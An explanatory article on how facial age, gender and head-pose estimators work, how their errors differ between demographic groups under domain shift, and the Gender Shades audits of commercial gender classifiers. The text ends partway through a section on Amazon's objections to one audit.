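# Age, gender and head-pose estimation from face images: how accuracy differs between demographic groups when the images change

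## How software estimates age, gender and head pose, and how its errors are compared between groups

Facial age, gender and head-pose estimation software infers from a photograph how old a person is, which gender category applies to them and which way their head points. Shops and websites use age estimation to stop under-age customers from buying alcohol or viewing adult pages, and driver-monitoring systems rely on head pose. All three tasks differ from face recognition. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024), a test report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that recognition compares two photographs to establish whether they show the same person, while age estimation uses one photograph, which the operator can then delete.

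All systems that estimate age, gender and head pose make errors, and the errors are often larger for some groups of people than for others. The size of the difference depends on the model, the group, the photographs and the measure of error. Two groups can have equal errors on one measure and very different errors on another.

### From photograph to estimate

*Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* (Athar, Koner and colleagues, 2026) describes SwinAge, a system that checks whether the face of an applicant to Aadhaar, India's national identity programme, fits the date of birth they declare. An operator takes the photograph. A small neural network, the face detector, then locates the face and marks five landmarks on it: the centres of the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth.

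The software then aligns the face by finding the shift, rotation and scaling that bring the five landmarks closest to fixed positions in a template of 112 by 112 pixels. This turns a face tilted towards one shoulder upright and makes distant and near faces the same size. But the correction works only in the plane of the picture, and the template is designed for a nearly frontal face, so a head turned to the side comes out distorted.

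A much larger network, the backbone, converts the aligned pixels into features, a list of numbers that summarises the face. The network learns how to compute these numbers during training. *Test-Time Adaptation for Regression by Subspace Alignment* (Adachi, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2024) studies an age model in which the list has 2,048 entries. The last layer multiplies each entry by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant to give the estimated age in years. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are close to the labels on a large set of example faces (1.45 million for SwinAge), so the meaning of the output depends on what the labels record.

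How much the early steps matter depends on the rest of the system. SwinAge's average error was 2.94 years when Athar and colleagues trained it with alignment and 3.77 years when they trained it without. Paplhám and Franc (2023), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Age Estimation*, found much smaller effects when they compared three procedures: cropping the face as detected, rotating the crop until the eyes are level, and normalising rotation, position and scale together. The results most likely differ because Athar and colleagues used a backbone already trained on aligned faces and left it unchanged, whereas Paplhám and Franc retrained the whole network on each collection of images. They also found that the choice of last layer and training objective, which most papers on age estimation aim to improve, made no significant difference once the network had been pretrained on other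 images.

For gender, the last layer produces a score for each category, and the software reports the category with the highest score. For head pose, it produces yaw, pitch and roll, or numbers from which those angles can be calculated. One backbone can serve age, gender and head-pose estimation. In *FaceXFormer*, Narayan, VS and colleagues (2024) built a network with a shared set of features and separate outputs for nine tasks, including these three. They note that the tasks conflict, because alignment can remove the variation in head position that pose estimation has to measure.

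Software can also estimate head pose without the backbone. *STAG-Net* (Lindamulage, Mohottala and colleagues, 2026) extracts 68 or 478 three-dimensional landmarks from the face, expresses their positions relative to the nose, and feeds only those coordinates to a very small network. At extreme angles, the weak point was the landmark detector, which failed to find usable points, rather than the network that computes the angles. General-purpose models that accept both text and images can estimate a person's age from a plain request, without the specialised steps. Athar and colleagues tested three of these models on the Aadhaar photographs and measured average errors between 4.16 and 5.14 years, compared with 2.94 years for SwinAge.

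### Three tasks with three kinds of label

Age is the easiest of the three to score because estimates can be compared with a recorded date of birth, though that record can be wrong. Aadhaar's age labels are the birth dates that applicants declared, and the programme wanted the software because some applicants lie. Athar and colleagues therefore describe their figures as agreement with the declared record, not with chronological age.

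Head pose is measured in angles, and a 30-degree turn to the left is the same for everyone, so the quantity has no obvious link to demographic group. The labels come from sensors or fitted face models and also have faults. Lindamulage and colleagues found 36 physically implausible annotations in AFLW2000, a standard test collection.

Gender is harder to label because people disagree about what the label should record. Recorded sex is the entry in a document such as a passport or visa file. Perceived gender is the category an onlooker assigns after seeing the face. Gender identity is a person's own sense of their gender, which a photograph may not show. The three can differ for the same person, and critics of gender classifiers dispute whether a correct label can be determined from an image at all.

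Comparing errors on all three tasks helps to separate explanations that a single task can't distinguish. If software estimates one group's ages badly, the cause may be the training data, the photographs, or real differences in how faces age. Real differences between groups are less likely to explain a gap in head-pose errors, because the angle means the same thing for everyone. For gender, part of a measured gap may come from the labels.

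### Measures of error

The signed error is the estimate minus the truth, so a positive age error means the software overestimated the person's age. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the errors, ignoring their sign, in years for age and degrees for pose. For gender, the usual measure is the error rate, the share of faces whose output differs from the label. An invented example with five people shows how the signed error and the MAE can differ.

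| Person | Group | True age | Estimate | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 17 | 25 | +8 |
| 2 | A | 34 | 36 | +2 |
| 3 | B | 17 | 14 | −3 |
| 4 | B | 28 | 23 | −5 |
| 5 | B | 54 | 47 | −7 |

Both groups have an MAE of 5 years. The mean signed error is +5 years for group A and −5 years for group B, but only −1 year over all five people, which hides the opposite errors in the two groups. A shop selling goods with a legal age of 18 might use Challenge-25, a rule that accepts anyone estimated at 25 or older and asks everyone else for further proof of age. The shop would accept the 17-year-old in group A without proof. In group B, it would ask for proof from the 17-year-old and also from a 28-year-old who is entitled to buy.

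The false positive rate (FPR), which measures the first of these failures, is the share of under-age people whose estimated age is at or above the challenge age. In the example, it is one out of one in group A and none out of one in group B. Challenge-T is the Challenge-25 rule with any other age T in place of 25.

Real tests also find mean errors with opposite signs for different groups. In NIST's results for an algorithm from the German firm Dermalog, the mean signed error at age 27 was −2.1 years for women born in West Africa and +2.1 years for men born in East Africa. An algorithm with a low MAE can still place many people on the wrong side of an age threshold. SwinAge had an overall MAE of 2.94 years, but when Athar and colleagues applied a threshold of exactly 60, it placed 21.4% of people aged 60 or over, by their declared date of birth, below it.

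Signed error also changes with age. Athar and colleagues found that their models overestimated the ages of young people and underestimated those of old people on nearly every dataset they tried. On CACD2000, a set of celebrity photographs, the mean error was +5.8 years for people under 20 and −8.8 years for people 60 or older, but only −0.9 years overall. Two groups with different age profiles will therefore show different signed errors even if the software's errors are the same for both at each age, so a fair comparison has to hold age constant.

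The R² score compares the model with a very lazy alternative, a constant guess equal to the mean of the true values:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances of the true values from their mean)

A perfect model has an R² of 1, the constant guess has an R² of 0, and a model that does worse than the constant guess has a negative R². In the five-person example, R² is 0.84 overall, 0.53 for group A and 0.89 for group B. The groups have equal MAE, but R² is higher for B mainly because the true ages in that group are more spread out, which makes the constant guess's errors larger. R² is useful for comparing results on the same people under changing conditions, but it can mislead when used to compare groups with different spreads.

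A subgroup gap can be reported as a difference or a ratio, and the choice can change how large the gap looks. SwinAge's MAE was 2.79 years for men and 3.10 for women, a difference of 0.31 years and a ratio of 1.11. Error rates of 1% and 3% differ by only two percentage points but by a factor of three. With more than two groups, many studies report the worst-group error, which is the model's highest error on any subgroup. *Mind the GAP* (2024), a paper on training methods, instead uses the lowest accuracy across the groups in the test data. NIST also uses the Gini coefficient, a measure from the study of income inequality. It is the average difference between pairs of groups divided by twice the mean, so 0 means perfect equality.

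Worst-group error figures are reliable only when the groups are large, because the highest of a dozen noisy estimates will often belong to a small group whose error is high by chance. NIST's sample of 17-year-olds in immigration-office photographs contained 1,563 East Asian men but 316 West African men. Athar and colleagues had 42 images of 26 transgender people, too few to report on.

Two testing practices can make any of these figures look better than they should. One is leaving out faces that the software could not process. For example, the pose errors that Lindamulage and colleagues report for the Biwi collection cover only frames in which the landmark detector succeeded, so if it missed one group's faces more often, those failures would not raise the average error. The other is letting the same person appear in both the training and the test photographs. Paplhám and Franc surveyed papers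 that used MORPH, the most popular collection for comparing age estimators, and found that only about a tenth kept each person's photographs in just one of the two sets.

### Recording who belongs to which group

Before anyone can compare groups, someone has to assign people to them.

- With self-report, people name their own group, usually from a list that somebody else drew up.
- Country of birth comes from official files and stands in for ethnicity, with obvious misfits among migrants and their children.
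- An annotator's guess is a judgement that a stranger makes from the photograph, so the annotator's own errors and assumptions become part of the measurement.
- Fitzpatrick skin type is a dermatological scale of how skin reacts to the sun, which many researchers use as a measure of skin tone and which NIST declines to use.

Each choice limits the gaps a test can find. Hanaoka and colleagues sorted 34 countries into six regions and left out places with much transcontinental immigration, such as the United Kingdom, France and the United States. Their West African region combines eight countries, and Nigeria alone is home to Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo and many other peoples. If an algorithm did badly on one of these peoples and well on another, the regional average would hide the difference. Finer labels don't help if they are unreliable. NIST ignored the race labels on the mugshots in the same evaluation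 for this reason.

### Three kinds of domain shift

All these measures describe how a model performs on one set of photographs. Domain shift is a difference between the images a model was trained on (the source) and the images it is used on (the target). *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* (2024), a survey, lists several types, three of which matter most for faces.

**Covariate shift** is a change in how the photographs look that leaves the right answer for any given photograph the same. NIST's collections include portraits from immigration offices, taken with dedicated lighting and plain backgrounds, and webcam pictures from border desks, where officers work under time pressure, heads turn and bright backgrounds leave faces dark. For people aged 18 to 24, the mean absolute error of Incode's age estimates rose from 3.0 years on the office portraits to 4.5 on the border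 pictures, while Neurotechnology's fell from 3.7 to 3.4.

Artificial damage to images can reduce accuracy far more. Adachi and colleagues trained an age model on clean pictures from UTKFace, a public collection of face images, then tested it on pictures corrupted in 13 ways, each at the highest of five severity levels. The R² score was 0.66 with altered brightness, −2.54 with the most common type of random noise, and −3.91 with reduced contrast. A score of −3.91 means the squared errors were almost five times as large as those from guessing the average age for every face.

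In **subpopulation shift**, the groups' shares of the data change while the faces within each group stay the same. Suppose a model has an MAE of 3 years for one group and 6 for another. If the groups make up 80% and 20% of the test photographs, the average error is 3.6 years. If the model is then used where the groups are equally common, the average rises to 4.5 years, although neither group's error has changed. The worst-group error is 6 years in both places. In the extreme case, the training data lack a group entirely. Adachi and colleagues tested this by training head-pose models on one gender and testing them on the other.

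**The relation between face and label changes.** The same picture now has a different correct label, which the survey calls concept shift. APPA-REAL, another public collection, labels each photograph with the person's real age and their apparent age, as judged by onlookers. Athar and colleagues scored one model against both labels on the same pictures, and the MAE was 4.75 years for real age and 4.22 for apparent age. The relation could also change even if the label is defined the same way. If people in the target population have spent more of their lives in strong sun, the same creases may belong to a younger person.

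The same reasoning applies to groups within a single test set. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) distinguishes, among other cases, label shift from presentation shift. In label shift, the groups differ in how common each label is, but people with the same label look alike across groups. Presentation shift is the reverse, with equally common labels but differences in how people with the same label look. In age estimation, label shift may mean that one group contains more old people, whose ages are harder to estimate, while presentation shift may mean that its 40-year-olds look unlike those in another group. Comparing people of the same age removes the gap in error caused by label shift but not the gap caused by presentation shift.

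Outside a laboratory, the shifts usually occur together. Around 80% of the people in MORPH are African American, and most of its pictures are frontal mugshots. AFAD, another age-estimation collection, consists mainly of Asian faces. Paplhám and Franc found that models trained on either of these two did worst when tested on other collections, which they attributed to the narrow range of people and images. Switching from MORPH to celebrity photographs changes the demographic mix, the cameras and the poses at once, so an investigator cannot tell from the rise in error alone which of these changes caused it.

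## Why errors differ between groups and change when the images change

When a model moves from one photo collection to another, several things can change at once. A calculation with invented figures can separate these changes and show how an error gap between two groups arises, and why it can grow, shrink or reverse even though the model is the same.

### Group shares and the average

A model's average error over a population is the sum of the groups' errors, each multiplied by that group's share of the people:

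overall error = (share of A × error of A) + (share of B × error of B)

Subpopulation shift, a change in the proportions of the groups, can change the overall error even when the error within each group stays the same. If the mean absolute error (MAE) for age is 2 years for group A and 4 years for group B, the overall MAE is 2.2 years when A makes up 90% of the people and 3.0 years when the groups are equally common.

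The same arithmetic makes harm to a small group hard to see in the average. If B's error doubled to 8 years in the 90/10 population, the average would rise only from 2.2 to 2.6 years. If A's error also fell to 1.5 years, the average would be 2.15, slightly better than at the start. Ordinary training minimises this kind of average over the training images, so an adjustment that lowers A's error by 0.1 years and raises B's by 0.8 counts as an improvement, because 0.9 × 0.1 is more than 0.1 × 0.8.

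*WILDS* (2020), a collection of test problems on domain shift, therefore sets a different goal for subpopulation shift, which is to minimise the error for the worst-performing group. Some training methods minimise that error directly.

A group's error depends on more than its share of the training data. In *Relative Age Estimation Using Face Images* (2025), the age model was most accurate for people aged 15 to 24, even though some older age bands had similar numbers of training images. The paper attributes the difference mainly to how much people of the same age vary in appearance.

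### Pull towards the mean age

A face gives only uncertain evidence of age. Suppose this evidence amounts to a reading x, which equals the true age plus random noise. The noise averages zero and has a spread (standard deviation) of s years. The ages in the training data have mean m and spread t. A model that minimises squared error should not report x itself. It does better by moving x part of the way towards m:

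estimate = m + k(x − m)

To find the best k, write d for the person's distance from the mean age and u for the noise, so that x − m = d + u. The error of the estimate is then k(d + u) − d, or ku − (1 − k)d. If the noise is unrelated to age, the mean squared error is k²s² + (1 − k)²t². Raising k lets in more noise, and lowering it pulls everyone closer to the mean. The total is smallest when

k = t² / (t² + s²)

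With perfect evidence, s is 0 and k is 1, so there is no pull. As the evidence gets worse, k approaches 0 and the model estimates nearly the same age for everyone. *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (Khani and Liang, 2019) uses the same factor, which statisticians call attenuation bias, to study gaps between groups.

If the training ages have a mean of 35 years and a spread of 12 years, k is 144/160 = 0.90 when s is 4 years and 144/208 = 0.69 when s is 8 years.

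| True age | Average estimate when s = 4 | Average estimate when s = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 18.8 | 22.5 |
| 35 | 35.0 | 35.0 |
| 60 | 57.5 | 52.3 |

The two columns could describe two groups in the same training set. If the camera exposes one group's faces badly, and the network learns to rely less on badly exposed faces, the software will estimate teenagers in that group to be several years older than other teenagers.

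The formula also implies that the variance of the estimates is k times the variance of the true ages. Athar and colleagues measured this ratio for their models as 97.3% on the Aadhaar photographs and 82.4% on AgeDB, a celebrity collection. Estimates for under-20s were 0.3 years too old on Aadhaar and 4.8 years too old on AgeDB, as expected if the pull is stronger on AgeDB. The fit is imperfect at older ages, where the Aadhaar model underestimated people aged 60 or over by 2.2 years. Athar and colleagues attribute this partly to the data, which stop at age 75. The noise also grows with age, from an MAE of 0.75 years for the youngest children to around 4 years from age 45 upwards, so using a single value of s is a simplification.

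Groups can have different signed errors even when the noise is the same for everyone. Suppose two-thirds of people are in group A, whose average age is 30, and one-third are in group B, whose average age is 45. The overall mean is still 35. With a spread of 12 and s = 8, the model overestimates ages in group A by 1.5 years on average and underestimates ages in group B by 3.1. Khani and Liang proved that such gaps remain in linear regression even with unlimited training data. They also added equal noise to real data on crime rates, law students and school pupils. The gaps widened where the groups had different averages, but not between male and female law students, whose averages were nearly identical.

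A model that knows each person's group instead pulls each age estimate towards the mean age of that group. In the example, this reduces the average signed error to zero in both groups. But if ages are equally spread out in both groups, the average estimate for a 17-year-old is 22.3 in group A and 28.3 in group B, from equally good photographs. Khani and Liang showed that this kind of gap depends on the ages in the training data, so it persists in a target population where both groups have the same average age. Without group information, the difference in average signed error disappears when the groups' average ages match. Face networks usually receive no group label, but a face often shows signs of the person's group, so a network may behave more like either kind of model.

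The same pull affects head pose and gender. If training heads face forward on average, with a spread of 30 degrees in yaw and noise of 10 degrees, the average estimate for a head turned 60 degrees is 54 degrees. For gender, the pull is towards the category that was more common in training. Suppose 80% of the training faces are labelled "man", and a certain kind of face is twice as common among women as among men. Only a third of such faces in the training data belong to women, so the software will report "man". In a target population with equal numbers of men and women, two-thirds of such faces belong to women, so that answer is usually wrong.

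### Images unlike those in training

The formula for k applies to a model trained on images as noisy as those it is used on. A model trained on clear photographs keeps its k of 0.90 when s rises from 4 to 8. Its average estimate for a 17-year-old stays at 18.8, but the spread of its estimates doubles from 3.6 to 7.2 years.

Even this assumes that the new noise averages to zero, and real networks can respond to unfamiliar images in other ways. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested networks on eight datasets of images and text. As the inputs became less like the training data, the outputs tended to drift towards the best constant guess, which for an age model trained on squared error is the mean training age. They traced the drift to the networks' internal features, which shrank from layer to layer on unfamiliar inputs until fixed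 constants in the network dominated the output.

Increasing blur had this effect on an age model trained on UTKFace. Impulse noise, which scatters bright and dark pixels over a picture, made the features grow instead of shrink, and the model estimated higher ages. Kang and colleagues suggest, though they are not sure, that the network had learned to associate uneven texture with wrinkles. Both kinds of damage raise the estimate for a 17-year-old, but for a 60-year-old, blur would lower it and impulse noise would raise it.

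In the UTKFace tests by Adachi and colleagues, R² was 0.41 with defocus blur but about −2.5 with each of three kinds of random noise. Drift towards the mean age of the test set cannot explain scores below 0. They observed that the features the model extracted from corrupted faces had shrunk almost to a single point. If the model was therefore giving nearly everyone the same age, a score of −2.5 would put that age about 1.6 standard deviations from the true mean.

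### How a threshold magnifies a gap

An age check uses each estimate to decide whether someone passes, so a modest difference in estimated age between two groups can become a large difference in how often each group passes. Suppose the estimates for 17-year-olds in each group follow a normal distribution.

| Estimates for 17-year-olds | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean estimate | 18 | 20 |
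| Spread | 3 | 3.5 |
| MAE | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| FPR under Challenge-25 | 1.0% | 7.7% |
| FPR under Challenge-30 | 0.003% | 0.2% |

B's MAE is one and a half times A's, but its FPR under Challenge-25 is almost eight times as high. This is because the challenge age is 2.3 standard deviations above the mean estimate for A but only 1.4 above it for B, and the tail of a bell curve shrinks quickly over that range. If B's mean estimate were 14 instead of 20, its MAE would be the same but its FPR would be below 0.1%.

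Raising the challenge age to 30 cuts the difference between the groups from 6.7 percentage points to 0.2, but increases the ratio from 8 to nearly 70. It also requires more adults to show proof of age. The very small rates depend on assuming that errors follow a bell curve, but real errors include large ones that a bell curve makes almost impossible. One of the worst errors that Athar and colleagues found on public collections was an estimated age of 75.5 for a celebrity labelled as 16. They attributed some failures in the celebrity's collection to wrong labels or faulty face detection. Tests such as NIST's therefore measure false positive rates directly instead of calculating them from a bell curve.

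Improving a model's overall accuracy can make an age check worse. With clear photographs, a mean training age of 35 and s = 4, the FPR for 17-year-olds under Challenge-25 is about 4%. For the same model on photographs with s = 8, it rises to 19%. Retraining on the noisy photographs would lower the squared error over the whole population, but it would also pull the estimates more strongly towards 35, raising the FPR for 17-year-olds to 33%.

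SwinAge shows a similar contrast between average error and decisions. Its MAE was 2.07 years for people around 18 and 3.76 years for people around 60. With a threshold of exactly 18, it classified 2.4% of people aged 18 or over as younger than 18. With a threshold of 60, it classified 21.4% of people aged 60 or over as younger than 60. Part of this ninefold difference arises because most people over 18 are much older than 18, whereas everyone over 60 in the data is within 15 years of 60. Athar and colleagues conclude that an audit should compare groups by the decisions they receive, because a gap of 0.3 years between men and women is a poor measure of harm.

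### A ceiling on the error in a new domain

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit on a classifier's error in the target domain. It covers yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a person is 25 or older, and other measures of error need other versions. Apart from an allowance for limited samples, it is:

target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + λ

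The **source error** is the share of wrong decisions on images like those used in training. A developer can measure it with labelled photographs.

The **divergence** measures how much the source and target images differ in ways that matter to the family of classifiers the developer is choosing from. Any two classifiers in the family have one rate of disagreement on source images and another on target images. The divergence is twice the largest difference between those two rates for any pair. If two classifiers disagree on 5% of office portraits and 15% of webcam pictures, the divergence is at least 0.20. Measuring disagreement requires no labels. Ben-David and colleagues estimate a closely related distance by training a classifier to tell source images from target images. The distance is zero if the classifier does no better than chance and at its maximum if it is always right.

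The last term, **λ**, is the lowest combined error on source and target that any single classifier in the family can achieve. It is large when no classifier in the family fits both, for example because the source labels record real age and the target labels record apparent age. Calculating λ requires target labels, which the developer usually lacks.

The proof compares the trained classifier with the joint classifier, the one that achieves λ. The trained classifier's error on the target is at most the joint classifier's error there plus the rate at which the two disagree there. That rate is at most their disagreement on the source plus half the divergence. Their disagreement on the source is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the limit.

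With a source error of 3%, half the divergence at 10% and λ at 4%, the target error is at most 17%, though it could be 3% or less. The allowance for limited samples raises this limit by an amount that depends on the complexity of the classifier family, measured by its VC dimension. For a VC dimension of 1,000 and a million unlabelled images from each domain, the allowance at 95% confidence is 68 percentage points, which raises the limit from 17% to 85%. The bound is more useful for explaining what can go wrong than for predicting an error rate.

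A bound on the extra error for the whole population can also hide how much the error could rise for a subgroup. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) splits the extra error in a new domain into two parts. One part comes from changes in the classes' shares, and the other is the sum of the distances between each class's old and new images, weighted by the class's share in the new domain. The same split works for demographic groups if the relation between face and label stays the same. Suppose the shift can add up to 2 percentage points of error for a group with 90% of the people, and up to 40 points for a group with the other 10%. The weighted sum is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 40 = 5.8 points. A developer who sees only that total would not know that the smaller group's error could rise by 40 points.

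Pooling the images before measuring the distance can hide even more. Suppose half the customers are in group A, photographed in bright shops, and half are in group B, photographed in dim ones. In the target, the groups swap shops. The overall mix of bright and dim images stays the same, so a comparison of pooled brightness shows no shift, even though the lighting has changed for both groups. *Domain Adaptation via Rebalanced Sub-domain Alignment* (2023) proves that a bound based on distances between matching subgroups is at least as strong as one based on the pooled distance, but only under assumptions that rule out such swaps. One assumption is that each source subgroup is at least as close to its counterpart in the target as to any other target subgroup.

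When researchers know exactly what has changed, distances of this kind can predict performance well. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) compared ways of dividing biased training data into subgroups before rebalancing it. Across four datasets, the remaining distance from an unbiased mix correlated at 0.73 to 0.97 with how well the models performed on unbiased data. According to the paper, this calculation was possible only because the researchers knew how the subgroup shares would change and assumed that nothing else would change.

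### A model can be fair on the source and unfair on the target

A model whose errors are equal across groups on the source data may not keep them equal when the photographs of one group change more than those of another. *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) sets out conditions under which equality carries over. For error rates among people with the same true label, people with the same label and group must look the same in both domains. In an age check, the FPR for 17-year-olds in each group would carry over to a new town if 17-year-olds of that group looked the same in the photographs there, even if the town had a different mix of groups and ages. A new camera can break this condition by changing how they look in the photographs.

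Schrouff and colleagues tested two medical models, one of which identified skin conditions from photographs after training on 12,024 cases from two US states. The largest difference in its accuracy between age groups was 1.05 percentage points on US test cases and 12.86 points on 1,843 cases from Colombia. The Colombian patients were older and had a different mix of conditions. Images of patients of similar age with the same condition also differed between the two countries, so they did not meet the requirement that such images look alike.

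The other model predicted which intensive-care patients would stay longer than three days. Schrouff and colleagues trained it on general units and tested it on cardiac units. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was about 7 points in both, but patients aged 45 to 64 went from a disadvantage in the general units to an advantage in the cardiac units. The researchers then adjusted the predictions to equalise error rates between age groups in the general units. This reduced the accuracy gap to 0.8 points in those units but increased it to 11.4 in the cardiac units.

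For example, suppose age-estimation software overestimates group A by 2 years on the source images and is right on average for group B. The developer subtracts 2 years from every estimate for A, which removes the gap. In the target images, the lighting is different, and the uncorrected software would be right on average for A and 2 years too high for B. With the correction, A's estimates are 2 years too low and B's are still 2 years too high, so the correction has widened the gap from 2 years to 4.

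Fairness can change even if nobody looks any different. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) studies cases in which the frequency of an outcome changes by different amounts in different groups. Suppose an age check accepts 5% of under-age customers and 80% of adults in both groups. If 10% of each group's customers are under age, about 0.7% of the people accepted in each group are too young. If the under-age share rises to 40% in group B alone, 4% of the people accepted in B are too young, although the false-positive rate is still 5% in both groups. The paper assumes that the developer has labels for the source data but not for the target data, where labels are often expensive or arrive late, so the developer cannot measure the new error rates directly.

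### Small subgroups and sampling error

A measured gap between groups can also come from chance in who was tested. If an age check wrongly accepts 8 of 100 under-age people from a subgroup, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 4% to 15%. With the same 8% error rate among 10,000 people, it runs from 7.5% to 8.5%. Testing a hundred times as many people makes the interval only about ten times narrower. Even if the check wrongly accepts none of 100 under-age people, the result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

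Sampling error affects average errors in years in the same way. If the MAE is 4 years and individual error sizes have a standard deviation of 3 years, the interval is 3.4 to 4.6 for 100 people and 3.94 to 4.06 for 10,000. A difference between two groups is less certain than either group's figure, because both figures contain sampling error. With 100 people in each group, the difference has a margin of error of about 0.8 years. A difference of 0.31 years, the size of SwinAge's gap between men and women, could be distinguished from chance only with at least about 720 people in each group.

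Chance also inflates the worst-group error. If a test covers 12 groups of 100 people and the true MAE is 4 years in every group, the highest measured MAE will be about 4.5 years on average.

The formulas behind these intervals assume that each photograph shows a different person and is correctly labelled. FG-NET, a public collection of faces at different ages, has 984 images of only 82 people, so its results are much less certain than results from 984 different people would be. Athar and colleagues found a mean signed error of −14.1 years for FG-NET's oldest age group, which they traced to a single mislabelled image. A confidence interval also applies only to the kind of image tested. An error rate measured on ten thousand office portraits is precise for office portraits but may be wrong for webcam images.

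### What the theory leaves open

These formulas cannot identify which groups will lose accuracy, or how much. They would still hold if groups A and B in the examples were swapped. To predict the gap at a particular shop till, a developer would need to know how noisy the evidence of age from that shop's camera is for each group, how old each group was in the training data, and how the network responds to unfamiliar images. That response can differ even in direction, as it did with blur and impulse noise. Dim light might hide detail in darker faces, and a strong flash might wash out lighter ones. Only a test with people from each group can show which effect dominates and whether the gap is half a year or five years.

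## Audits of gender classifiers

Auditors test a finished product by collecting photographs, labeling the people in them, submitting the photographs through the interface customers use, and comparing the errors between groups. They don't need access to the model or its training data, which companies seldom disclose. The audits that drew the most attention tested gender classifiers, and the companies named in them changed their products within months.

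### The parliamentarians' portraits

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial gender classifiers on a set of photographs they had compiled. Earlier tests provided little information about accuracy on people with dark skin. NIST had already found that nine algorithms were between 1.8 and 12.5 percentage points less accurate on women's faces than on men's, but it used country of origin as a stand-in for ethnicity, and none of the ten locations in its study was in Africa or the Caribbean. IJB-A, a US government test set designed to be geographically diverse, contained 500 people, of whom about 22 were women with darker skin.

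The new set, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, consists of the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. Buolamwini and Gebru chose these countries because they ranked high for the share of women in parliament and because most of their people have skin near the light or dark end of the skin-tone range. Politicians are public figures with known names, and parliaments publish their portraits under permissive licences.

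Three annotators, including the researchers Buolamwini and Gebru, labelled each person's gender and skin type, and a dermatologist made the final decision on skin type. Skin type was judged from the photograph on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, without an instrument or the scale's questionnaire. To allow for one-point errors, Buolamwini and Gebru merged types I to III into "lighter" and types IV to VI into "darker". The annotators labelled gender as "male" or "female" based on the person's name, titles such as Mr or Ms, and appearance.

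In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a service from the Chinese company Megvii. They included Face++ because earlier research had found that face recognition systems from Western and Asian countries tended to work better on people from their own regions.

| Error rate, 2017 (%) | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
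|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

The paper's totals only add up if its error rate for women is the share of women whom the software labelled male. For Face++, errors of 21.3% among about 566 women and 0.7% among about 704 men make roughly 125 mistakes, or 10% of all the faces, which matches the table. However, the paper defines the error rate as one minus the positive predictive value, which for women would be the share of faces labelled "female" that belonged to men.

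Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the set but between 61% and 72% of the mistakes. Splitting the results only by gender or only by skin would have understated this. The Face++ error was 21.3% for all women and 16.5% for all people with darker skin, but 34.5% for darker-skinned women. Merging the six skin types also hid differences between them. In her testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, in *Facial Recognition Technology (Part 1)*, Buolamwini (2019) separated the types and reported an error as high as 47% for women, where random guessing between two categories would give 50%.

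Sampling error can't explain gaps of this size. The set has about 271 darker-skinned women, so the 95% confidence interval for Microsoft's 20.8% error rate on them runs from roughly 16% to 26%, far above Microsoft's error rate for any other group.

### What the companies changed

Buolamwini and Gebru sent the paper to the three companies in December 2017, without naming the products, and published it with the names in February 2018. All three released new versions, IBM after 66 days and Microsoft and Face++ after about 190. In *Actionable Auditing*, Buolamwini and Raji (2019) repeated the test on the same portraits in August 2018. They added Amazon, which was selling its Rekognition service to police forces, and Kairos, a small face recognition firm.

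| Error rate (%) | Darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Darker-skinned women, August 2018 | Lighter-skinned men, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 4.1 | 0.5 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 17.0 | 0.3 |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4 | 0.0 |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5 | 0.0 |

Microsoft's product misclassified about 56 darker-skinned women in 2017 and about four in 2018. The improvement for darker-skinned women did not come at the expense of anyone else, since the overall error of the three products also fell, by between 5.7 and 8.3 points. The newer software's high accuracy on the same portraits also weakens one possible explanation of the original gap, that portraits of people with dark skin contain too little information.

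It is less certain that the audit caused the improvement. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so there is no way to tell how fast products improved when no audit had named them. The timing does support a link, as does the fact that IBM and Microsoft both referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their updates. Both companies credited better training data, but neither described the data in enough detail for anyone to check.

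The companies may also have improved more on these portraits than on faces in general. The researchers had not released the benchmark, but the paper described it in enough detail for others to rebuild it from the parliaments' websites. IBM built its own version and reported an error rate of 3.5% on it for darker-skinned women, compared with the 17.0% that Buolamwini and Raji measured.

Most of this difference probably comes from how IBM counted. Its product gives each answer a confidence score, and IBM counted only answers scoring above 99%, whereas the auditors counted every answer, using whichever label scored higher. Suppose the software scores above 99% for 60 out of 100 women and mislabels two of them, then mislabels 15 of the other 40. The error rate is 3.3% by IBM's method and 17% by the auditors'. The lower rate applies only to customers who discard the less confident answers. It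 also leaves out the people with the lowest scores, who were not spread evenly across the groups. In the 2017 test, IBM's scores were close to 100% for people with lighter skin and ranged down to about 75% for darker-skinned women.

### Amazon's objections

Amazon disputed the re-audit the day after it became public. In AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, Matt Wood, who managed artificial intelligence at Amazon's cloud division, called the research misleading and made four main objections.

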